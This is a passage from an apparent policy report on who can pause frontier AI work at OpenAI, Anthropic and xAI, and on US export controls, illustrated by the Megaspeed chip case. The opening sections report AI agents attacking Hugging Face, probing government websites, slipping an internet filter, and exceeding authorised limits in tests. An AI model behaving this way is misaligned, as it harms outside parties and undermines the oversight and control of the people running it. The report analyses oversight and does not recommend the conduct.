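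These employees had operational power, since they could have ended the evaluation, but they did not understand what they were seeing. OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible for the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to the police. Nobody has said publicly whether the safety committee knew about the earlier warnings.

The first large pause came in August. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release (Axios, 2026). In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It cited the Hugging Face attack and a preliminary finding that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its own safety policy.

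That policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls for further development to stop when a model reaches the critical level. But OpenAI wrote the policy, decides when a model has reached that level, and can change the text. Not For Private Gain points out that the company restarted its largest run before it had updated the policy to say which safeguards such a model needs. OpenAI itself decided to pause and later to resume, but the public accounts don't show whether Altman, the board or the safety committee made either decision.

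A broader pause followed in September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools. The Associated Press (2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its new safeguards, and named no outside body that had to agree.

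In the third case, Reuters (2026), relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The safety committee has the power to make this kind of decision, but the reports do not say that it made this one, and management could have reached the same decision without it.

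The federal government is the outsider that could most plausibly have forced any of these stops, since a government order had shut off two of Anthropic's models in June. But that order concerned models already in use, and stopping training inside a company may need a different legal power. The attorneys general could have gone to court, but probably not in time to affect a two-week pause. A supplier could have switched off its machines, perhaps in breach of contract.

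Independent evaluators could not have done it. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that an outsider to most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. In September Altman promised outside evaluators permanent access of the kind employees have. With such access, they might have noticed the agents' messages sooner but would still have had to persuade someone at OpenAI to act.

The 2026 pauses are good evidence that people inside OpenAI can stop its work. Outside pressure also clearly mattered, since the August pause came after Hugging Face had made the attack public. But nobody has seen what happens when OpenAI wants to continue and somebody else wants it to stop, so the pauses provide very little evidence about whether outsiders can stop it.

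### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, has separated votes from money even more thoroughly. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors but has no claim on profits. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders can decide who fills the other three seats.

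Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors and are a separate body from the board, which avoids the problem at OpenAI, where nearly the same people sit on both boards. But the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, and has to work through the directors it elects. The trust may also keep its power only as long as the people it is supposed to watch allow it to, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

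Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, and both also supply its computers. Their shares have no vote on general matters, though they are called Class N, the same name OpenAI uses for the shares that control its board. As at OpenAI, the suppliers' power comes from contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. A supplier with that right could penalize a developer for a long pause without cutting off its computers, because a developer that stops releasing models may miss its targets. Zinner cautions that such rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Outsiders can read some of these terms because a company that sells shares to the public has to file its important contracts.

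Power at xAI is concentrated in Elon Musk, who runs the business formed by its merger with SpaceX. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists Musk's voting arrangements among those that Anthropic drew on for its own. No foundation or trust stands between him and the board. Investors such as Humain, a Saudi company that put $3 billion into xAI, get a stake without control. SpaceX owns much of the hardware that xAI uses, so no cloud company could cut off most of xAI's work. Anthropic rents Colossus 1 from Musk's company, which could in principle switch off some of the computers its competitor uses.

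A regulator would find the person in charge fastest at xAI, but nobody else inside the company would have a formal power to refuse. At OpenAI, the power to stop work is spread more widely, and several parts of it are unknown.

| Power | Who has it at OpenAI | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint | The foundation's board appoints the corporation's directors | Whether other shareholders can remove a director |
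| Veto | The safety committee can halt a release; the foundation can block a sale or a change of mission | Whether the committee can also halt training |
| Cut off | Each cloud company can switch off the machines it runs; investors can refuse new money | When the contracts allow a supplier to suspend service, and with how much warning |
| Order | OpenAI's board and managers; courts and governments within their legal powers | Who inside OpenAI ordered the 2026 pauses; which authority, if any, could stop a training run in time |
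| Reverse | OpenAI can withdraw a model from its own service or restart a paused run | Whether Microsoft must also withdraw the model; whether the safety committee must approve a restart |

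## Megaspeed: a chip buyer whose controller was in dispute

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware while its public records and daily management suggested that different people controlled it. A Singaporean businessman was its owner on paper from late 2023, but when American agents inspected the company in June 2025, they interviewed someone else as its chief executive. Neither Singapore nor the United States has announced charges against Megaspeed, but in November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted its access to American technology on grounds of risk, without having to settle who controlled it.

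### From game company to chip buyer

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese video-game developer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025*. Accounts differ on the developer's ties to the Chinese state. Shilov writes in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that state investors backed the developer. US Senator Tom Cotton called it government-owned, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026).

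In March 2023 the company took the name Megaspeed, and all its shares passed to Huang Le Ltd, a British Virgin Islands company. Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident whose Chinese name is Huang Le, became a director and managing director that month. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that she held both posts until November 2023.

The shares changed hands again that November, and Megaspeed's sole owner is now Swiftdata, a Singapore company set up in October 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Tan Yong Pong, the businessman behind Swiftdata, became a director there on 31 October 2023 and at Megaspeed less than two weeks later. He and a company secretary are the only officers on file at either firm. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days after the change of ownership, according to Financial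 Express' *What is Megaspeed?*, which cites *The New York Times*.

Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, could not establish where Tan was. They found that the address of another company he owns was a co-working space that had no record of the company. This doesn't prove that he was holding the shares for somebody else, and he has since signed a public statement as Megaspeed's chairman and chief executive.

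Financial Express reports that trade records suggest Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, bought more than $4.8 billion of AI processors and servers between June 2024 and February 2026. Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, a Vietnamese summary of an October 2025 *New York Times* investigation, says most of the chips came not directly from Nvidia but through the American arm of a Chinese company that had faced penalties for supplying technology to the military. Megaspeed installed the chips in Malaysia and Indonesia and rented out the computing power to customers including Alibaba, the Chinese technology group.

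Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million to almost $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. Yet Khaleej Times reports that its 2024 cash flow statement showed only $844,555 going into investments. Credit from suppliers or lenders, or advance payments from customers, probably financed most of the growth. Whoever provided that financing may have had some power over the company that a share register would not record.

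### Six accounts of who was in charge

Nvidia gave its view of Megaspeed's ownership to *The New York Times* in October 2025. Culper Research, an investment firm that had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall, published a different view in May 2026. In November 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs gave its account in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), and the US Commerce and Justice Departments gave theirs in a joint statement released by the Department of Justice (2026). Megaspeed also gave its own account that month.

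| Account | Who controlled Megaspeed |
|---|---|
| Company records | Tan's company has owned all the shares since November 2023, when Huang stopped being a director |
| Nvidia | A company based outside China owned and ran it, and it had no Chinese shareholders |
| Culper Research | An employee said Huang was "actually still our boss"; Alibaba had secretly financed the company |
| Singapore's government | Huang was chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers" when police investigated her |
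| US Commerce and Justice Departments | Huang was chief executive in June 2025 |
| Megaspeed | Huang left on 30 August 2025 and has no role; Tan is chairman and chief executive |

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a chief executive can own no shares and have no seat on the board. Every entry in the register may therefore be correct, even if it doesn't show who directed the company. Anyone who checked it in 2024 would have thought that Huang had left Megaspeed, but the company now dates her departure to 21 months after she left the board.

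The best evidence about Huang's role comes from Singapore, where police interviewed her and concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. The ministry, not a court, described her as one of the "key controllers", and it did not name the others or explain what her control consisted of. She might have been acting for herself or carrying out someone else's orders.

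The register supports what Nvidia said about shareholders, but it can't show who ran the company. Nvidia also said its staff had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no sign of chips going to China. But Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, four months before giving these assurances. It may have been acting cautiously while the government investigated, but a regulator who relied on its public statements would have missed an important warning.

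Culper Research stood to profit if its report lowered Nvidia's share price, and its claim about Huang rests on an unnamed employee. The employee's remark is consistent with Megaspeed's own account if it was made before September 2025, but contradicts that account if it was made later. The allegation about Alibaba, which Benzinga's *Tip of the Iceberg* also reports, would explain how Megaspeed grew so fast with so little cash, but a loan from anyone else would also explain it.

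Megaspeed says that media claims about its business lack verifiable evidence. According to the Los Angeles Times, it has hired outside lawyers to investigate, and it said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit chip transfers. AP reports that it has also hired an American law firm to count its chips. A count could show whether the chips are still where Megaspeed says they are, but not who has controlled the company.

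### What the law required when the chips were sold

At the time, US export rules restricted where advanced chips went and who received them, but largely did not restrict who used them over a network. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes how a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent time on the same chip in Malaysia, and how a cloud company did not break the chip rules merely by selling it that time. Sending chips to Singapore or Malaysia did not in itself require a licence until November 2026, when Commerce added that requirement in the same rule that began to restrict remote access.

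A sale could still have been illegal, most clearly if someone had moved the servers on to China without a licence. According to Znews, Megaspeed might also have had the chips shipped on a Chinese company's behalf, so that the tenant was really the buyer. Investigators could use Alibaba's alleged financing, along with the contracts, to argue that Megaspeed had bought the chips for Alibaba, although the financing would not make Alibaba an owner.

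Ownership also mattered because, since late 2023, US rules had required a licence for advanced chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips went to another country. Nvidia's assurance about shareholders addressed this test.

Huang's control of Megaspeed would not by itself have made a sale illegal, because the rules restricted sales by company and destination. But her control might have helped a prosecutor indirectly. If she ran Megaspeed from Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China, officials could have argued that its real headquarters were there.

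### What Singapore found

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police had to look for a breach of Singapore law. In February 2025, the police and customs service began investigating whether several companies, including Megaspeed, had made false declarations when buying servers.

In a separate prosecution for this offence, three men told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that companies in the Aperia Group would be the end-users of servers, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026). Prosecutors say this was false. Because the alleged fraud is in what the buyers told the suppliers, prosecutors do not have to show who ultimately controlled the buyer, but they do need evidence of what the buyer meant to do with the servers.

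In Megaspeed's case that evidence was abroad. The companies under investigation had exported the servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else. On 24 June 2025 American agents carried out a post-shipment check, an inspection of whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. The Ministry of Home Affairs says Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed from this check. Singapore's police interviewed Huang the same day and took her passport because she did not live in Singapore.

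Police also wanted information from Supermicro, an American server supplier, but it cooperated only to a limited extent. The police raised this with US authorities in July 2025 and have asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help several times since September 2025. The ministry says they have received little help.

In February 2026, after consulting prosecutors, the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information about her role, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. Megaspeed remains under investigation, as do six other people. None of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

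Singapore identified a person it considered a controller and kept her passport for eight months, but it could not build a case against her because the police could not prove where the servers had gone. Checks on the chips' location might have supplied some of the missing evidence.

### Why Commerce waited

The American investigation began in 2024, after Commerce noticed activity it considered suspicious. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. After the inspection in June, the Justice Department took charge of a criminal investigation. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that the joint statement identifies no charges, no particular items and no legal provision that Megaspeed may have broken.

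American officials also reportedly suspected that Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November 2026 that the Justice Department had not reached that conclusion, and Beijing called the allegation unsubstantiated. Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage. The Associated Press could not reach her for comment, according to the Los Angeles Times.

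Commerce could have acted without a criminal case by putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, its list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive goods covered by US export rules. According to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury, State and War Departments and the US Trade Representative had supported a listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen". Senator Maria Cantwell said Commerce had received national security warnings since autumn 2025.

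Bessent's explanation is incomplete. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce agency that runs the list, says a committee adds companies by majority vote. Commerce chairs the committee, and the Departments of Defense (which the administration now calls the War Department), Energy and State have seats, as does the Treasury "where appropriate". If the Treasury took part, it could have joined State and Defense to outvote Commerce. Either the case did not come to a vote or the support was weaker than Bessent suggested.

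Commerce has not publicly given its reasons. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the Justice Department asked Commerce's agents to pause their work, which could explain some of the delay. Keeping the investigation secret could not explain much of it, since the agents had already interviewed Huang. Commerce had added no company to the list since October 2025, so it may have been avoiding new listings in general. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced Commerce's handling of the case, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

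The delay would have mattered less if Nvidia's "no sell" list had worked. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says Megaspeed went on buying chips after June 2025, and he has asked whether the ban covered its subsidiaries. Trade records support his account, showing purchases by Speedmatrix for eight months after Nvidia imposed the ban. Unlike a government listing, Nvidia's internal list does not bind a server company that already has Nvidia chips in stock.

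### What the listing changed

Commerce filed the listing on 23 November 2026. It covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Megaspeed, its owner Swiftdata and its subsidiary Speedmatrix. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and Commerce will normally refuse. According to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*, the committee cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that Commerce did not claim to have proved any diversion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, had resigned on 12 November amid national security questions about Megaspeed. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* reports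 that the board reinstated him on the day of the filing.

McGuire doubts that the listing will do much. Commerce did not give the seven companies a "Footnote 4" designation, which would have extended the ban to more foreign-made goods, and most of Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. Megaspeed already needed a licence for those chips under the November rule, and it can now expect to be refused one. Less powerful foreign-made chips may still get through.

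The listing also includes Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, says Apex obtains computing capacity in Southeast Asia for its parent. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Commerce listed Apex and Megaspeed together, but that does not establish that Alibaba financed or directed Megaspeed.

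Even the Affiliates Rule, which is based on what listed parties own, would not cover a new business set up by the same people unless the seven companies held shares in it. The listing may make it hard for Megaspeed to replace or expand the machines already in Malaysia and Indonesia, but whoever holds the administrator credentials can still run them.

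## US export rules that follow ownership and remote use

Commerce restricted Megaspeed by putting seven companies on the Entity List by name. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs US export controls, has also written two rules that can apply to companies it has not named. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extends the restrictions on a listed company to the companies it owns, but BIS suspended the rule after six weeks as part of a trade truce with China. The remote-access rule of November 2026, which is in force, requires a licence for chips going to a foreign data centre that rents substantial computing power to Chinese companies, whoever owns the data centre.

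### How the Affiliates Rule counts ownership

Until September 2025, a listing restricted a company's branches in the same country but not its subsidiaries, because a subsidiary is "legally distinct" from its parent. A listed company could therefore set up a new company to buy restricted items. BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it had put substantial effort into finding such companies and adding them to the list one by one.

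The Affiliates Rule replaces this approach with a 50% test. It covers any foreign company in which one or more listed parties own a combined 50% or more, directly or indirectly. A listed party is one on the Entity List, on a separate list of military end users, or under certain Treasury sanctions. BIS adopted the test that the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control has long used in sanctions law, so that exporters could reuse checks they already ran.

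If one listed company owns 30% of a customer and another owns 20%, the total is 50% and the rule applies. The two owners don't have to be connected or act together. If they face different restrictions, the stricter ones apply to the customer, even if they come from the owner with the smaller stake.

A listed company that owns 49% of another company does not trigger the rule, even if it can appoint the whole board, which would count as control under the US banking test. BIS chose a test that an exporter can apply using a share register, but it misses some companies that a listed party controls.

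BIS tried to limit this drawback. It treats a significant minority stake, shared directors or other signs of control as a "red flag", so the exporter has to investigate further before shipping. The committee that runs the Entity List can still add a company below the 50% ownership threshold by name. BIS also asked the public whether the threshold should be lower.

BIS counts chains of ownership one link at a time. Once listed parties own at least half of a company, that company is also restricted, and its entire stake in the next company counts toward the threshold there. In BIS's example, two listed companies own 35% and 15% of Company C, which owns 50% of Company D. The rule covers both C and D, although the listed companies' combined economic interest in D is only 25% (50% × 50%). If D owned 50% of another company, the rule would cover that company too, even with the listed companies'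 interest down to 12.5%.

The same method can exempt a company in which a listed party has a much larger interest. If a listed company owns 49% of a holding company that owns all of a data centre, the rule covers neither the holding company nor the data centre.

| Ownership (A and B are listed; C and D are not) | What counts | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A owns 30% of C, B owns 20% | 30% + 20% = 50% | Yes |
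| A owns 49% of C and appoints its board | 49% | No, but it is a red flag |
| A owns 35% of C, B owns 15%; C owns 50% of D | 50% of C, then 50% of D | Yes, to both |
| A owns 50% of C; C owns 30% of D, A owns 20% of D directly | 50% of C, then 30% + 20% = 50% of D | Yes, to both |
| A owns 49% of C; C owns 100% of D | 49% of C, then nothing | No, to either |

If an exporter knows that a listed company is among a customer's owners but not how much it owns, the exporter must find out, apply for a licence, or identify an exception that allows the sale. An application must name the listed owners and explain how the exporter tried to determine their share and why it could not. If BIS establishes that the share is below 50%, it returns the application because no licence is needed.

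The rule can bind an exporter before anyone has worked out who owns the customer, but this duty starts only when the exporter knows there is a listed owner. If a listed owner hides behind a nominee, the exporter may see no reason to ask. Liability is strict, so BIS can still hold the exporter liable regardless of what it knew, but BIS would first have to find the hidden owner itself.

The rule took effect on 29 September 2025. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, and BIS later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The suspension also covers the duty to investigate an unknown ownership share, so for now a subsidiary of a listed company is restricted only if BIS has listed it too.

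### From the AI Diffusion Rule to a rule on rented chips

The Biden administration had tried a much broader approach. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set out a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that divided countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

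That announcement kept the older licence requirement for chips going to companies with Chinese parents, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains, but it did not address renting chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how chip imports rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

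The remote-access rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. It removes the country tiers and a control on model weights, but keeps US authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

### What the remote-access rule requires

Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to restricted customers. A restricted customer is a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Being aware that the chips are highly likely to go to such a data centre counts as knowing.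 BIS reviews applications case by case.

TPP, the measure of chip performance in US export rules, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8), and 758 H100s are enough to exceed the threshold of 12 million. The National Law Review puts the figure for Nvidia's newer B300 at 223 chips, which would fit in four of Nvidia's large server racks.

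By frontier AI standards, 758 H100s is a small amount of compute. Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents, has about 400 times as much. At 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s would need almost 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act's threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company export more than twice the computing power of 758 H100s to each customer every year without a licence.

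Operators can't avoid the threshold just by dividing chips among several buildings. The rule adds together the computing power that restricted customers can use at "linked data centres", which are sites that share resources and workloads over a network as a single system. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as covering the access that restricted companies receive, which suggests ten Chinese companies with 100 H100s each would together exceed it. But one Chinese company could probably rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators without any of them exceeding it.

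The rule also covers some customers who are not Chinese. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it applies if an exporter has reason to know that a data centre serves a company that trains AI models for a restricted company or provides models to one. That could be very broad, since selling a Chinese company an account might count as providing it with a model.

#### Customer records and changes of use

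A chip supplier must obtain information from the data centre about its know-your-customer checks, including whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping.

The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre begins to provide restricted customers with more computing power than the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, even though they have not moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that whoever has the chips then needs a licence, even if that company had no part in the original sale. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing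 Power* (2026) explains that suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient about the requirement.

Data centres that already served restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, from 19 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift, so it is unclear whether an operator that misses the deadline has broken the law or only risks losing future supplies.

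An exception covers commercial recommender systems, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop. The data centre must provide the computing power only for that purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new content does not qualify. Outsiders may find it hard to check how the computing power is used, because the same chips can run a recommender system and train a language model later that day.

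#### Licences by country

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the recipient plans to do with them. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to the National Law Review (2026), each report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, and the type and number of chips. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, but other law firms' summaries mention only the five countries.

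Under this part, almost everyone needs a licence, and a recipient that wants the main exemption has to show that it has an American parent, so BIS doesn't have to find the Chinese companies first. A company gains nothing by hiding its parent unless it can pass as American.

The exemption doesn't apply to the limit on serving restricted customers. An American cloud company still needs a licence to provide them with more than 12 million TPP from a data centre in Malaysia. It wouldn't need one under this rule to serve them from Texas, because chips in the United States have not been exported. The rule is meant to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power, but it doesn't cover data centres in the United States, which presumably has more computing power than any other country.

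### What the rules would have meant for Megaspeed

The Affiliates Rule would probably not have applied to Megaspeed before November 2026. On paper, Tan's company Swiftdata owned all of Megaspeed, and Swiftdata was not on the Entity List. Alice Huang's position as chief executive would not have counted as ownership, and neither would the secret financing that Culper Research says Alibaba provided.

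The rule would have been more useful once BIS had decided to act. If it had been in force, BIS could have listed only Swiftdata, and the restrictions would have passed to Megaspeed and then to its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Because BIS had suspended the rule, it had to list all three. If the rule returns in January, the restrictions will also apply to any other foreign company in which the listed companies own at least half.

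The remote-access rule fits Megaspeed much better because it depends on whom Megaspeed served, and Alibaba was reportedly a customer. Even at $100,000 per H100-equivalent, far above the actual price, the $4.8 billion that Speedmatrix reportedly spent would have bought 48,000 H100-equivalents. Alibaba would have exceeded the threshold by using less than 2% of them.

If Megaspeed still serves Alibaba on that scale, it needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Suppliers who know about the arrangement need a licence to send Megaspeed more chips, and failing to ask about it doesn't exempt them. Chips going to Malaysia or Indonesia need a licence in any case. BIS can apply these rules without deciding whether Tan, Huang or somebody else controls Megaspeed.

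BIS, the supplier and the data centre still have to identify the customer. This is easy if Alibaba rents the chips in its own name, and not much harder if it uses a subsidiary such as Apex, the Singapore company that BIS listed alongside Megaspeed, because Apex's ultimate parent is in China. If an independent Singapore company rents the chips and trains models for Alibaba, somebody has to learn about their contract to identify Alibaba.

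A tenant with Megaspeed's own paperwork would be harder still. The data centre's operator would see a Singapore company with a Singaporean owner and would probably conclude that it didn't need a licence. But if Huang were running the tenant from Hong Kong, the tenant might count as Chinese and therefore be a restricted customer. The operator would have to settle the same question about control that Singapore's police spent months investigating, without their powers to interview Huang under caution or take her passport.

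Lawyers also disagree about how much control matters. Most summaries by law firms say that whether a licence is needed depends on where the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is. Jones Day says the requirement also covers companies that people in restricted countries own or control, and Holland & Knight thinks BIS's guidance on customer checks may extend "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. The difference matters for a Singapore company owned directly by a person in Shanghai, because it has no parent company.

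#### BIS's claim about past sales

BIS also claims that some remote use already required a licence. Its October 2023 rule restricted chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. BIS now says the rule always covered chips for a data centre where such a company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the total compute. It says the rule also covered sales in which the Chinese company was the real purchaser, directly or indirectly.

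BIS's reading could affect Megaspeed's earlier purchases. Under that reading, a supplier that knew Alibaba would use more than half of a Megaspeed data centre needed a licence for those chips at the time. Investigators would need to know how much computing power Alibaba used, which Megaspeed's usage records might show, but would not need to prove that Alibaba owned or ran Megaspeed.

Companies have good reason to dispute this reading. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". BIS advises companies that violated the 2023 rule to report themselves, but a company that relied on BIS's earlier advice may reasonably think it has nothing to report.

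### Who pays for the checks

Both rules shift work from BIS to companies. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* calls the Affiliates Rule's duty to investigate ownership "eye-popping". Exporters that once searched for a customer's name in a government database now have to find out who owns the customer, and who owns those owners. BIS concedes that this takes more time, especially when the owners are private companies, and that its database would no longer include every restricted company.

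BIS replies that exporters should already be doing these checks to comply with sanctions, and that they can buy ownership data from specialist firms. This is a fair answer for a bank or a large chip company, but less so for a small supplier with little experience of sanctions. BIS expected its main change to the Entity List rules to add only 170 licence applications a year. That number is a poor measure of the total cost, because exporters have to check many customers to find the few that need a licence.

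The main complaint about the cost of the remote-access rule is its low threshold, which WilmerHale expects to affect more companies than the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders would have. But the old exemption counted chips sold to a customer, while the new threshold counts only the computing power available to restricted customers. A data centre of any size with no restricted customers has to document its checks but doesn't need a licence under this part of the rule.

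Raising the threshold would reduce the number of licences but make it easier to split work among operators. Three unconnected data centres could already provide one Chinese company with almost 2,300 H100s, each staying below the threshold. If the threshold were ten times higher, they could provide almost 23,000.

### Whether BIS can reach foreign operators

BIS can fine an American supplier or seek its prosecution, but it has much less power over a Malaysian data-centre operator with no business in the United States. BIS claims authority over that operator through the chips, which remain subject to US export rules after the sale.

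The legal basis for controlling remote access is uncertain. US law clearly lets BIS control the export and re-export of chips, but renting out computing power is a service, and the chips stay where they are. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill.

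For new sales, BIS can reasonably reply that when it requires a licence to ship a chip to a data centre that serves Chinese companies, it is regulating an export according to how the buyer will use it, as end-use controls have long done. Its case is weaker for chips that were already in a data centre before November 2026, because there is no new shipment. BIS deals with this by calling a change of use a transfer, but a court may not agree that a chip has been transferred when only the tenant has changed.

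Even without a court, BIS can deny an operator more chips. Denial is a serious threat to a company that wants to keep growing, because chips become outdated quickly. It matters much less to a company that has all the chips it needs or was going to close within a few years anyway. The operators most determined to evade the rules may therefore be the ones that denial would hurt least.

Washington can also pressure the countries that host the data centres. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce may use import restrictions or Entity List designations to respond to countries that tolerate evasion. It also reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysian inspectors could compel an operator to comply in ways American officials cannot.

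### Enforcement capacity and trade talks

BIS will have much more information than before. For the five countries, it should receive a licence application or a monthly report for most lawful shipments of advanced chips. If it compares these records with each other and with customs data, it could notice a new company that suddenly orders thousands of chips, as Megaspeed did in 2024.

It is unclear whether BIS has enough staff to investigate and to follow up on what they find. BIS said that adding subsidiaries to the Entity List took significant time and resources. Commerce took from 2024 to 2026 to investigate and list Megaspeed, a single group of companies, though not all of that delay was due to a lack of staff. The remote-access rule could require BIS to investigate the customers of data centres worldwide.

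Under the rule's presumptions, BIS does not have to prove who a data centre's customers are if the data centre refuses to tell its supplier, because the refusal alone can stop the next shipment. The presumptions help much less if the data centre supplies false records. A customer's use of rented chips leaves no customs record, so BIS would need usage logs, a witness, or help from another government to show that the data centre's records were false.

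It is also unclear how much BIS wants to enforce the rule. Its announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. The White House could insist on enforcement even if Commerce were reluctant. But the officials who decide on licences and investigations work at BIS, and the earlier dispute over listing Megaspeed showed how slowly they can move when agencies disagree.

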